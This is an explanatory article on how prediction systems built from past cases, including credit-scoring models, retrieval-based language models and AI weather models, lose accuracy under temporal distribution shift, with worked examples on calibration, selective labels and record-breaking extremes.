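# How well automated decisions based on past cases hold up when conditions change

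## How past cases become decisions, and the ways conditions can change

Lenders, hospitals and weather services repeatedly make the same kinds of decisions about risk, such as whether to grant a loan, which patient to treat first or when to issue a storm warning. Many now leave part of this work to automated systems based on past cases. These cases are stored records of earlier situations, usually with the decision someone made or the outcome that followed. Some systems are statistical models fitted to those records. Others are language models, programs that read and write text, which receive a few past cases or documents when they make a decision.

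Either way, the system is useful only to the extent that new cases resemble old ones. Statisticians usually assume that the cases used to fit a model and the cases it is later applied to come from the same distribution. Over time, this assumption fails to some degree. Temporal shift is any difference between the conditions under which the past cases arose and those at the time of use.

### One loan application

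*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes the full process of turning stored cases into a recommendation, using 1,345,310 loans issued between 2007 and 2018 from Lending Club, an American online lending platform. Each loan has a label, the outcome that the model is to predict, which records whether the borrower repaid in full or the lender wrote the loan off as a loss. About one loan in five ended in a write-off. Each loan also has 18 features, the pieces of information that the model receives as input, including the amount, the interest rate, the borrower's income and the number of recent credit inquiries. Tiwari left out the size of the last payment because it is known only after the loan has been issued and would give the model information about the outcome it is meant to predict.

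The next step is to fit the model with XGBoost, a program that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. The training cases, the past cases that determine the model's parameters, were the 1,119,699 loans from 2007 to 2016. After fitting, the model uses only the trees, not the loans.

One applicant from 2018 shows the remaining steps. The trees turned this applicant's features into a raw score of 0.90. A second function, fitted separately to make scores match observed frequencies, converted this to a default probability of 0.61. Because the probability was above the threshold of 0.23, the system classed the applicant as a predicted default. In Tiwari's design, a human reviewer makes the final decision.

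Choosing a threshold means weighing the loss from a default against the earnings from a repaid loan. If a default costs the lender L and a repaid loan earns G, refusing an applicant with default probability p pays when pL exceeds (1 − p)G, which is the same as p exceeding G/(G + L). A threshold of 0.23 would suit a lender for whom a default costs about 3.3 times what a repaid loan earns. The rule works only if about 23 in 100 applicants with a predicted probability of 0.23 go on to default.

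### Deciding with past cases at hand

A language model can use past cases without being fitted to them. In retrieval, a search program finds stored cases or documents and adds them to the model's input at the time of the decision. *Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version on 19 datasets. For each new case, a program found the eight most similar labelled cases. Distance was the square root of the sum of the squared differences between numerical features, put on a common scale, plus one for every categorical feature that differed. The language model then received the eight cases with their labels, along with the new case, and predicted the new case's label. Prompts for this kind of task can specify what the model should compare. The prompt in *TLRD* (2026) instructs the model to look for combinations of features that the current case shares with similar historical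 cases, and for critical features on which it differs from them.

Wang and colleagues compared the language models with a vote among the same eight cases, in which nearer cases counted for more. The vote was right 85.5% of the time and the best of four language models 85.3%; the other three scored 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points below the vote. Language models helped mostly when the eight cases split four against four, where the best one gained 3.6 points. All four were fairly small open models, so a stronger one might do better. Enlarging the store from 16 cases to the full training set raised the vote's accuracy from 72.8% to 85.5%, far more than any language model added to it.

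The labels in such a store can be past decisions rather than outcomes, and a past decision may have been wrong. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, for example, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed three past decisions beside a written refund policy.

A fitted model's parameters reflect old conditions until someone refits the model. A retrieval system's stored cases also reflect old conditions, but a case added today can affect a decision tomorrow.

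### What can change

X stands for the features of a case and Y for its outcome. P(X) describes how common each kind of case is, P(Y) is the overall outcome rate, and P(Y|X) is the risk for a case with given features. A model like Tiwari's estimates P(Y|X).

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 are salaried and 200 self-employed. Of these, 16 salaried applicants (2%) and 20 self-employed applicants (10%) default, for an overall rate of 3.6%. A model fitted to these cases predicts a 2% default risk for every salaried applicant and a 10% risk for every self-employed one.

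Suppose the mix shifts to 500 applicants from each group. Defaults rise to 60 (10 plus 50), or 6% overall, but the risk within each group stays the same. This is called covariate shift, where P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. The model's estimates still hold if the training cases included enough self-employed applicants to estimate their 10% default rate accurately.

Suppose instead that the mix stays at 800 and 200 but the default rate among the self-employed doubles to 20%. The overall rate becomes 5.6%. This is concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), and the model's estimates are now wrong for the self-employed, who are one applicant in five. A lender who watched only the overall rate might well worry more about the first case, where it was 6%.

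*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with rising wages, which slowly make an old model based on income fail. Its example of concept shift is a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. But the wage example also involves concept shift if a given income comes to indicate less security than it used to, because the risk at that income has then changed as well. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens* that the kinds of shift rarely occur in isolation in practice.

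Both of the changes above also changed the overall outcome rate, P(Y). González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, reserve the term prior probability shift for cases where P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the make-up of the defaulters and of the repayers, stays fixed. Among the lender's original 36 defaulters, 16 were salaried and 20 self-employed. If a recession raises defaulters to 60 per 1,000 applicants without changing the make-up of either the defaulters or the repayers, there will be about 791 salaried applicants and 209 self-employed, with risks of about 3.4% and 16%. P(Y|X) has changed, as in concept shift, but the odds of default have risen by the same factor, about 1.7, for salaried and self-employed applicants, so a single correction to every score repairs the model.

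It is hard to know which correction to make. Before any loan falls due, this lender sees only that the split of its applicants has changed from 800 and 200 to 791 and 209. If this is covariate shift, the old risks still apply and about 3.7% will default, but if it is prior probability shift, 6% will. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two.

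The kind of shift also depends on what the lender records. A lender that never asked how applicants earn their living could only give them all the same risk, 3.6%. When the mix moved to 500 and 500, applicants who looked identical in its files would default at 6%, so a change that is covariate shift for the better-informed lender is concept shift for this one. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) formally examines whether a covariate shift remains one when the features carry less information.

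### Four measures of performance

AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that the model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two defaulters have scores of 0.30 and 0.10, and three repayers have scores of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 0.83. Halving every score would not change the AUC.

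Halving the scores would ruin their calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If scores are calibrated, about ten of every 100 applicants who score 10% will default.

Precision and recall also depend on the threshold. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome, and recall is the share of all cases with the outcome that the system flagged. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 5%, it flags all 200 self-employed applicants. Twenty of them would default, so precision is 10%. Those 20 are among 36 defaulters in total, so recall is 56%.

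The table carries the same unchanged model through the two changes (tied scores count as half in the AUC).

| | Original conditions | Mix moves to 500 and 500 | Self-employed risk doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate the model forecasts | 3.6% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Actual overall rate | 3.6% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| AUC | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Precision | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Recall | 56% | 83% | 71% |

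In the last column, the model understates the risk of the self-employed by half, but its AUC, precision and recall have all risen. The model already ranked this group as riskier, and the group has become riskier still, so the ranking has improved even though the predicted probabilities are less accurate. Only comparing forecast rates with actual rates reveals the problem.

Real loans can show a similar split. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that AUC held steady or rose slightly on later loans, while the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), worsened by 0.047 to 0.049. The paper links this worsening to a higher default rate and does not count it as separate evidence that the relation between features and default had changed.

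Tiwari's model, by contrast, kept an AUC of 0.71 between the 2017 and 2018 loans, but its precision fell from 35% to 26%. The drop in the default rate from 23.1% to 15.8% is enough to explain this, since combining 2017's error rates with 2018's default rate gives a precision of about 25%. Some of the drop in defaults may be an artefact of how Tiwari selected the loans. He kept only those that had already been fully repaid or written off, so a loan issued in 2018 counted only if it had ended early.

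Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, is not very informative for such data. The model classified 65% of the 2018 loans correctly, while a rule that flagged no one would have classified 84% correctly but missed every default.

### Testing on later cases

All these figures depend on which cases the tester sets aside. The common method is to shuffle all the cases, fit the model on most of them and test it on the rest. The test cases then come from the same months as the training cases, so the test doesn't include any later changes. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of retail banking, identifies two other ways shuffling can make a model look better than it is. The training data may include information from after the test case, and closely related records may end up in both the training and test sets.

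A forward-in-time test removes most of this advantage by fitting on earlier cases and testing on later ones, as a lender must. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), for example, trains initially on loans issued before 2010 and evaluates year by year from 2010 to 2018.

In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) measured the difference between a random test and a test on a later day, using 40.4 million online ad showings over ten days, with clicks as the outcome. With logistic regression, a standard statistical model, the AUC was 0.746 in the random test and 0.732 when the model was trained on five days and tested on the next. Calibration worsened proportionally more, with the average gap between forecast and observed click rates rising from 0.0051 in the random test to 0.0092 on the later day.

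The amount by which the random test overstated performance varied. When Liu moved the training window forward by one day, the difference in AUC on the next day almost vanished, though the random test still understated the calibration error of logistic regression by about half. Part of the first gap in AUC may come from training size, because the random version had 20% more training rows than the first window and only 1% more than the second. Liu tested three models from each of the two training windows on each of the four days after that window, and ran these 24 comparisons with three random starting points. Each time, calibration error was lower on the random test in 20 to 23 of the 24. The random test therefore usually makes models look better than they are on later data, but no fixed discount will correct for this. Tiwari's AUCs of 0.720 on randomly held-out loans and 0.711 on later ones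 cannot supply such a discount either, because Tiwari warns that the two experiments had different set-ups.

Random tests can also favour the wrong model. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds of test on eight industrial datasets, including one on loan defaults, keeping the sizes of the training and test sets the same for both. The ranking of the methods changed, and XGBoost's lead over neural networks shrank on most of the datasets when the test cases came later, possibly because it had relied on patterns specific to the period. Published results can seldom be checked this way. Among 100 commonly used datasets, they found 53 in which the passage of time could matter, but only 15 with the timestamps needed for a forward test.

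Even a forward test covers only the period its cases span, and four questions remain. How much accuracy does the system lose under conditions that its training cases did not contain? What happens to a decision when the information behind it is irrelevant, misleading or out of date? How much is a correct decision still worth after decision latency, the time between an event and the action taken on it? Would an experienced loan officer, nurse or forecaster have done better with the same case?

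## Cases that are missing from a finite set of past cases

A kind of case can be missing from the records because it is rare, because an earlier decision kept anyone from learning its outcome, or because nothing like it has happened yet. Collecting more records in the same way helps only with rare cases. For example, a bank that refuses every applicant with large debts won't learn whether such applicants would repay, however many loans it makes.

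### Events too rare to appear

Suppose a bank has 3,000 past loans of one type and found no fraud in any of them. The risk of fraud may still be above zero. If every loan has the same probability p of being fraudulent, independently of the others, the probability of finding no fraud in n loans is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see how high p could plausibly be, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

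(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 3,000 loans, this upper bound is 0.1%. A bank that then made 100,000 such loans could therefore see about 100 frauds, even if conditions stayed the same.

The bound's 95% confidence level describes how often the method works. If the true rate were above 0.1%, at least 95 in 100 sets of 3,000 loans would contain a fraud. The confidence level is not the probability that this bank's rate is below 0.1%, which would also depend on what the bank knew about fraud beforehand.

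The bound is much weaker for subgroups. If 30 of the 3,000 loans went to farmers, the clean record rules out only fraud rates above about 10% among farmers.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If the loans came from 300 brokers with ten loans each, and a dishonest broker would falsify all ten, the bank has only 300 independent cases and the bound rises to 1%. It further assumes that the bank notices every fraud. If the bank detects only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Finally, the rule assumes that the fraud rate stays the same, which no number of past loans can guarantee.

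If a bank's past loans include no fraud, a model that repeats past frequencies would put the risk of fraud at zero. A more elaborate model also needs examples of fraud to work out which features go with it. If 0.1% of loans are fraudulent, the bank would need about 100,000 loans to expect 100 examples.

### Outcomes that earlier decisions hid

A bank receives 10,000 applications and approves 6,000. Of the approved applicants, 180 (3%) default. Nobody finds out how many of the other 4,000 would have defaulted. If 15% would have, that adds 600 defaults, and the rate among all applicants would be 7.8%, or 2.6 times the rate in the bank's files.

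This is the problem of selective labels, where outcomes are known only for cases in which earlier decisions allowed them to be observed. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) traces it to 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Courts learn how a defendant behaves on release only if someone releases the defendant, and hospitals know a blood value only if a doctor orders the test. Testing a model on later cases doesn't solve the problem. Tiwari's records contained only loans that the platform had issued, so even the forward-in-time test left out everyone the platform had turned away.

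A bank can recover some of the missing outcomes by comparing decision-makers who differ in strictness, a method that Ulichney and Coston credit to Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), among others. Suppose the bank assigns 1,000 applications at random to each of two loan officers. The stricter officer approves 600, of whom 18 default, and the more lenient one approves 800, of whom 40 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the additional 200 borrowers account for about 22 defaults, a rate of 11%. This gives the bank an estimate for some of the applicants its strict officer refuses, but it still has no outcomes for those whom both refuse.

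Another way uses the features on file. Suppose the bank's 10,000 applicants divide as follows.

| | Applicants | Approved | Defaults among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 6,600 | 5,400 | 54 (1%) |
| High debt | 3,400 | 600 | 126 (21%) |

If the officers looked only at debt and otherwise approved people at random, the approved applicants in each row represent the whole row. Applying 1% to all 6,600 and 21% to all 3,400 gives 66 plus 714 defaults, the correct total of 780. But if the officers interviewed the high-debt applicants and picked the 600 who seemed most reliable, 21% would be too low for the rest. And if they had approved no high-debt applicants at all, there would be no default rate to apply to that row.

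Ulichney and Coston extend this approach to a model that is about to move to a new place, where the mix of cases also differs. They estimate the average error the model will make there, before anyone has observed an outcome, under four assumptions:

- Among cases with the same features at the old site, those with a label have the same risk as those without.
- Cases with the same features carry the same risk at both sites, so the only difference is covariate shift.
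- Every kind of case at the old site has at least some minimum chance of receiving a label.
- No kind of case is more than a certain number of times as common at the new site as at the old one.

Under these assumptions, the expected error at the new site is the average, over all cases at the old site, of

[p_new(X) / p_old(X)] × [D / π(X)] × L

L is the model's error on a case, and D is 1 if the case's outcome is known and 0 if not. π(X) is the chance that the outcome is known for a case with features X, and the first ratio is how much more common such cases are at the new site. Suppose the bank opens a branch whose 10,000 applicants are half low-debt and half high-debt. The 600 high-debt borrowers with known outcomes must represent the 5,000 high-debt applicants, so each gets a weight of about 8.3, while each approved low-debt borrower gets a weight of 0.93.

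Large weights make an estimate unstable because a few unusual borrowers can change it a lot. The paper therefore uses a technique called double machine learning. It first fits a regression that predicts the model's error from a case's features, and averages those predictions over the cases at the new site. It then corrects the average using the weighted differences between actual and predicted errors on the labelled cases. Mistakes in the regression and in the weights affect the result mainly through their product, so a 10% mistake in each would leave a mistake of roughly 1% in the result.

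Ulichney and Coston ran their test on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive-care units. They fitted a model at a hospital with a typical mix of patients and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. In one set of experiments, they used real patients but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error. Older patients had a higher risk, and their chance of having a label fell as the experiment progressed.

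The joint method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting for covariate shift alone overstated the error, especially when labelling depended more on age. Correcting for selective labels alone worked when the mix of patients stayed the same, but not at these three hospitals. The joint method's advantage was less clear for total error, which also includes random variation. One of the simpler methods did about as well at each of two hospitals, and at the third the uncertainty was too great to tell which method was best.

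The authors then used real outcomes from four kinds of test, including one for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. These outcomes were known only if a clinician had ordered the test within the first 12 or 24 hours. For a heart-failure marker at two hospitals and low blood oxygen at one, the joint method's error figure was much higher than the unadjusted one from the original hospital. Nobody can check which figure is right, because the untested patients have no labels.

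The first assumption is also doubtful here. A doctor may order a troponin test because a patient has chest pain, but the features in this experiment (demographics, admission characteristics and type of unit) may only partly capture that pain. When Ulichney and Coston added an unrecorded factor that affected both labelling and outcomes, every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger. The same happened when they changed the risk associated with given features. Neither assumption can be tested directly from the data.

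A bank can avoid the first assumption by lending to a random sample of the applicants it refused and recording who defaults. If it lent to 200 of the 4,000, it would expect 30 defaults and could estimate the group's default rate to within about five percentage points. It would lose money on those loans, but it wouldn't have to assume anything about why its officers had refused people.

### Weather beyond the training cases

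Making more loans cannot give a bank data on a case that has never occurred anywhere. A prediction for a case outside the range of the training cases is an extrapolation. Weather forecasting is a good field for studying extrapolation, because record-breaking weather occurs somewhere every year and two very different kinds of model forecast the same events.

Traditional weather models start from the current state of the atmosphere and use physics equations to calculate how wind, pressure, temperature and moisture will change over the next few minutes. They repeat the calculation until they reach the day of the forecast. AI weather models are neural networks fitted to decades of past weather. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

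*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares a physics-based model with AI models on events outside the range of the training data. The physics-based model was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, Fuxi from a team in Shanghai, and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

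The study divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, it took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record, so a cell in California had separate heat records for August and September. The limits stayed fixed after 2017 because a new record would not have changed a model that nobody refitted.

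In 2020, this definition produced 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is a combination of a place and a time, so a single heatwave can account for thousands. HRES still performed better at almost all lead times (the time between making a forecast and the moment it is for) when the comparison included only the largest exceedance per month in each cell. The GraphCast version behind the 2020 forecasts had training data up to 2019, so some of these records may have been within its range, which slightly weakens the definition.

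For ordinary weather, all three AI models had lower wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times, and all but Pangu-Weather had lower temperature errors at most lead times. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest errors at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in forecasts for the next few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models also forecast too few records. They tended to miss the same ones, so consulting all three would have protected a forecaster less than consulting three models whose errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models make the same errors because they share training data.

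### The apparent cap on predictions

The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and this bias grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. If the old record at some place is 38°C and a model never forecasts more than that, its forecast will be at least 1 degree too low when the temperature reaches 39°C and at least 4 degrees too low at 42°C.

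Each decision tree in Tiwari's loan model sorts applicants into groups and gives everyone in a group the same value, so the model can't distinguish between incomes above its highest income cutoff. An applicant with ten times the highest income in the training cases receives the same score as an otherwise identical applicant just above that cutoff.

Neural networks have no such strict limit, but little controls what they do outside their training range. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues show several networks that fit the same training data almost perfectly but behave arbitrarily outside its range. In a weather model's training cases, the temperature at a given place never exceeds the local record, so fitting does not penalize a model whose predictions level off there.

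The equations in HRES, a physics-based weather model, describe how air moves and exchanges heat. They don't refer to past records, so they apply in the same way to an ordinary afternoon and to the hottest one ever measured. Physics-based models still have weaknesses. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) lists limited resolution, simplified treatment of rising warm air and systematic biases. None of these depends on the range of historical data.

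### Does the finding hold up?

A forecaster who predicted a record every day would do very well on a test that uses only record-breaking days, because the test would leave out every false alarm. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

Judging a forecast only on record-breaking days can also make a perfect forecast look biased. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know two days ahead, the temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 36°C and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The single forecast with the smallest average squared error is then 36°C. On days that pass the old record of 38°C, the temperature averages about 39.1°C, so the forecast is 3.1 degrees too low. It is 4.7 degrees too low on days that pass 40°C and 6.6 degrees too low on days that pass 42°C. The bias grows almost linearly with the margin over the old record, although the forecast has no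 cap or other fault.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this result and conclude that a growing bias is not enough to show a failure to extrapolate. That seems right, and it removes much of the support for the cap. But it doesn't by itself explain why HRES had a smaller bias than the AI models, because two forecasters with the same information would have the same average bias on the selected days, even if one gave the mean and the other picked one of the possible outcomes at random.

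Zhang and colleagues checked for the dilemma in several ways. They reported errors on all days as well as on records, and they counted false alarms when measuring how well each model identified records. HRES achieved higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall. They also selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using only those where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record. The results looked similar, though they came from far fewer cases.

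The choice of reference data matters more. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather, which HRES uses as its starting point. This is common practice, but it means the AI models and HRES are compared with slightly different estimates of the actual weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and measured every model against both references. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, for two-day forecasts of records in ERA5.

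| | Heat (°C), against ERA5 | Heat (°C), against ECMWF analysis | Wind (m/s), against ERA5 | Wind (m/s), against ECMWF analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| Fuxi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES scores worst of the four against ERA5 but best against ECMWF's analysis, on the same forecasts and events. For wind, it scores best against both, so the original finding is much more secure for wind than for heat. Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with the operational AI models against a single reference, and HRES won, but that reference was ECMWF's analysis, which favours HRES.

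Even the wind result depends partly on which cases are selected. When Van Velthoven and colleagues used only cases in which both an AI model and HRES had forecast a wind record, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5, but the results against ECMWF's analysis were mixed.

### Newer weather models

Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University, told Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, that the AI models in Zhang's test belonged to an older generation. These models are deterministic, which means that each produces a single forecast. Their developers fitted them to minimise average error, so their forecasts tend towards the middle of the possible outcomes. Newer models produce an ensemble of several dozen different forecasts, and the share of those forecasts that break a record gives the probability that it will be broken.

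Zhang and colleagues expected the newer models to have similar trouble because they learn from the same historical data. Two preprints from October 2026 tested this expectation on weather from 2022, and the results in both mostly contradicted it.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of heat over land from two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores for record heat were 21% and 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. In the July 2022 heatwave, London was hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier, while the AI models gave substantial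 probability to temperatures near the one observed.

Part of this advantage arose because the raw physics-based ensemble was poorly calibrated. Weather services usually correct such forecasts statistically before issuing them. A simple correction cut the share of records above every forecast to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI models, but the corrected ensemble's Brier score was still worse than theirs.

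These figures use ECMWF's analysis as the reference. Results against ERA5 were mixed, so Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again did better than the physics-based one, by 7–19% on the Brier score for records. But 50–52% of the station records were still hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

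Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how well four AI weather ensembles forecast record heat, cold and wind, using the records from 1979 to 2021 as thresholds. Their main score penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, all four AI models scored better than the physics-based ensemble at the record threshold, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. For wind, three models scored 16–19% better, and the fourth, a small version of a larger model, scored 29% worse.

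For heat, the advantage grew to 55–62% at thresholds that exceeded the old record by two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. This is weak evidence against a cap, because only 28 combinations of place and time passed that threshold in 2022, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from cases where no such record occurred. The physics-based ensemble predicted these extreme records 8.3 times as often as they happened, so a model could beat it just by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases where the records did occur, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble on a score that covers the whole range of an ensemble's forecasts.

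Wessel and colleagues, by contrast, found that the physics-based ensemble predicted about a third too few heat records. The two studies used different grids, reference data and thresholds. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the ensemble's own climate differs from that of ERA5, so limits taken from ERA5 may put it at a disadvantage.

Messori and colleagues, who reviewed 73 studies, are more cautious. They conclude that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events, but they call the evidence narrow. Their formal review covers only peer-reviewed work, so it excludes both October preprints. They also describe failures on weather that broke no record but had few precedents. For example, one AI model could forecast cold spells in Europe and Asia three to four weeks ahead, but did less well when atmospheric circulation was unusual and its training data contained few similar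 situations.

### Borrowing cases from elsewhere

The weather model GraphCast predicted Dubai's record rainfall in 2024 well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model may predict an event that is new to one region if it resembles past extremes in others. GraphCast was trained on weather data from around the world, which may have included many storms similar to Dubai's.

This is one event, and Zhang and colleagues did not test rain, so it doesn't contradict their results, but it does show a limit of their definition. A local record may still fall within the range of what a global model has learned from, and Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record. Zhang and colleagues chose their definition partly because a looser one, which counted any combination of values outside the region that the training cases enclose, would include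 almost every new case when there are many variables.

Simulations can supply artificial precedents when no real ones exist anywhere. Zhang and colleagues propose adding extreme events from climate models to the training data. They find encouragement in earlier work, in which an AI model forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms.

Several methods can now produce suitable events. *A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (2026) describes one of them, ensemble boosting. This method takes an extreme event in a climate simulation, goes back a few days or weeks, changes the humidity by amounts as small as rounding errors and runs the simulation again. Small differences grow quickly in the atmosphere, so the runs soon diverge. Three simulated heatwaves in the Paris region, with 12 starting days each and 100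 runs per starting day, yielded 3,600 heatwaves. Because these are all variations on three originals, they are worth far fewer than 3,600 independent cases.

Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to search for small changes to Fiona's starting conditions that would turn it into a storm like Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012. The resulting storm followed a similar track to Sandy's but was more intense, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They name training data as one possible use for such simulated storms.

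AI models can also generate extreme events that are missing from their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) tested a rainfall generator called StormGen. Its developers trained it on past storms but left out the 96 most extreme, including Hurricane Harvey. Given only the initial rainfall of each missing storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one, StormGen generated many storms in the range that its training data lacked. Generating a plausible storm is easier than forecasting when and where one will strike, but the result suggests that a model's output is not strictly limited to the range of its training data.

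It is still unknown whether a forecasting model fitted to simulated extremes would be better at predicting real record-breaking events. Any errors in the simulation would also carry over to the model. Weather simulations are at least based on well-tested equations. A bank simulating defaults in a recession deeper than any on record would have to assume how borrowers would behave, because its past cases cannot show this.

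## How accuracy changes as conditions move away from the training cases

Most models are never used on cases as far from their training cases as a record-breaking heatwave. Usually the new cases resemble the training cases, but their risks have changed since the model was fitted. How much accuracy falls then depends on the pattern of the change as well as its size.

### Gradual, sudden and recurring change

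Take the earlier lender, whose model gives 800 salaried applicants a default risk of 2% and 200 self-employed ones a risk of 10%. Suppose nobody refits the model and one of these things happens:

- Gradual change: everyone's odds of default rise by 10% a year for five years.
- Sudden change: mass layoffs raise the risk of salaried applicants to 12% within a month, while the self-employed stay at 10%.
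- Recurring change: every year, the self-employed have a risk of 5% in the summer half and 15% in the winter half.

| | Forecast default rate | Actual default rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.68 |
| After five years of gradual change | 3.6% | 5.6% | 0.68 |
| After the layoffs | 3.6% | 11.6% | 0.48 |
| Summer | 3.6% | 2.6% | 0.59 |
| Winter | 3.6% | 4.6% | 0.74 |

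The gradual rise affects both groups alike, so the model still ranks applicants as well as before and only its calibration gets worse. The layoffs make both ranking and calibration inaccurate. Salaried applicants are now the riskier group, but the model still ranks them as safer, which is slightly worse than guessing. In the seasonal case, the forecast is wrong all year, but the errors cancel out because the forecast and actual rates both average 3.6% over twelve months. A lender that checked calibration once a year would therefore find nothing wrong.

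The damage to the ranking depends mainly on which applicants a change affects, not on how fast it happens. A sudden rise in everyone's odds of default would leave the ranking almost intact, while the slow decline of one industry could eventually reverse it. Speed still matters because loans take months or years to default. After a sudden change, a lender may approve thousands of applicants before it sees the first unusual defaults.

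### The 2022 study of model ageing

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to measure how a model's prediction errors grow with the time since it was last trained. They used 32 datasets, covering flight delays at 15 American airports, closing prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They fitted four kinds of model to each dataset, giving 128 pairs of dataset and model: ridge regression (a form of linear regression), a random forest (an average of many decision trees), XGBoost and a neural network.

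Vela and colleagues simulated what happens when a model is put into use and never updated. In each of 20,000 simulations, a program picked a random date, fitted the model to the year before it and measured the mean squared error on test cases from that time. It then measured the error on cases from a random number of days later and divided this later error by the initial one. The researchers plotted this ratio against the model's age. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as accurate as when it was first fitted, while a ratio of 2 means that the squared error has doubled, so a typical error is about 1.4 times as large.

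Some pairs of model and dataset showed almost no decline in accuracy over several years, while in others the error rose gradually and occasionally fell again. One neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases, the median error barely changed but the spread widened, which made the model less dependable. Some errors rose and fell once a year, even for flight delays and waiting times whose raw data showed no seasonal pattern. On the weather data, a neural network trained on three months of data had a stronger yearly error cycle, with higher peaks, than the same network trained on a full year.

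Vela and colleagues observed some degradation in 91% of their 128 pairs, or about 116, a result often repeated as "91% of models degrade". They state no cut-off for degradation, so the count could include both a pair whose error doubled within months and one whose error rose slightly over years. Elsewhere in the paper they treat a model as accurate while its ratio is below 2, but they do not say whether the 91% uses this limit.

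The figure is also not an estimate of how many models now in use are getting worse. Of the 32 datasets, 26 came from airports and stocks, and results for 15 airports in one country are hardly independent. Vela and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model explained 70–90% of the variation at the start, and they avoided data with abrupt changes. All the models predicted quantities, so the study has no results on AUC or the calibration of probabilities.

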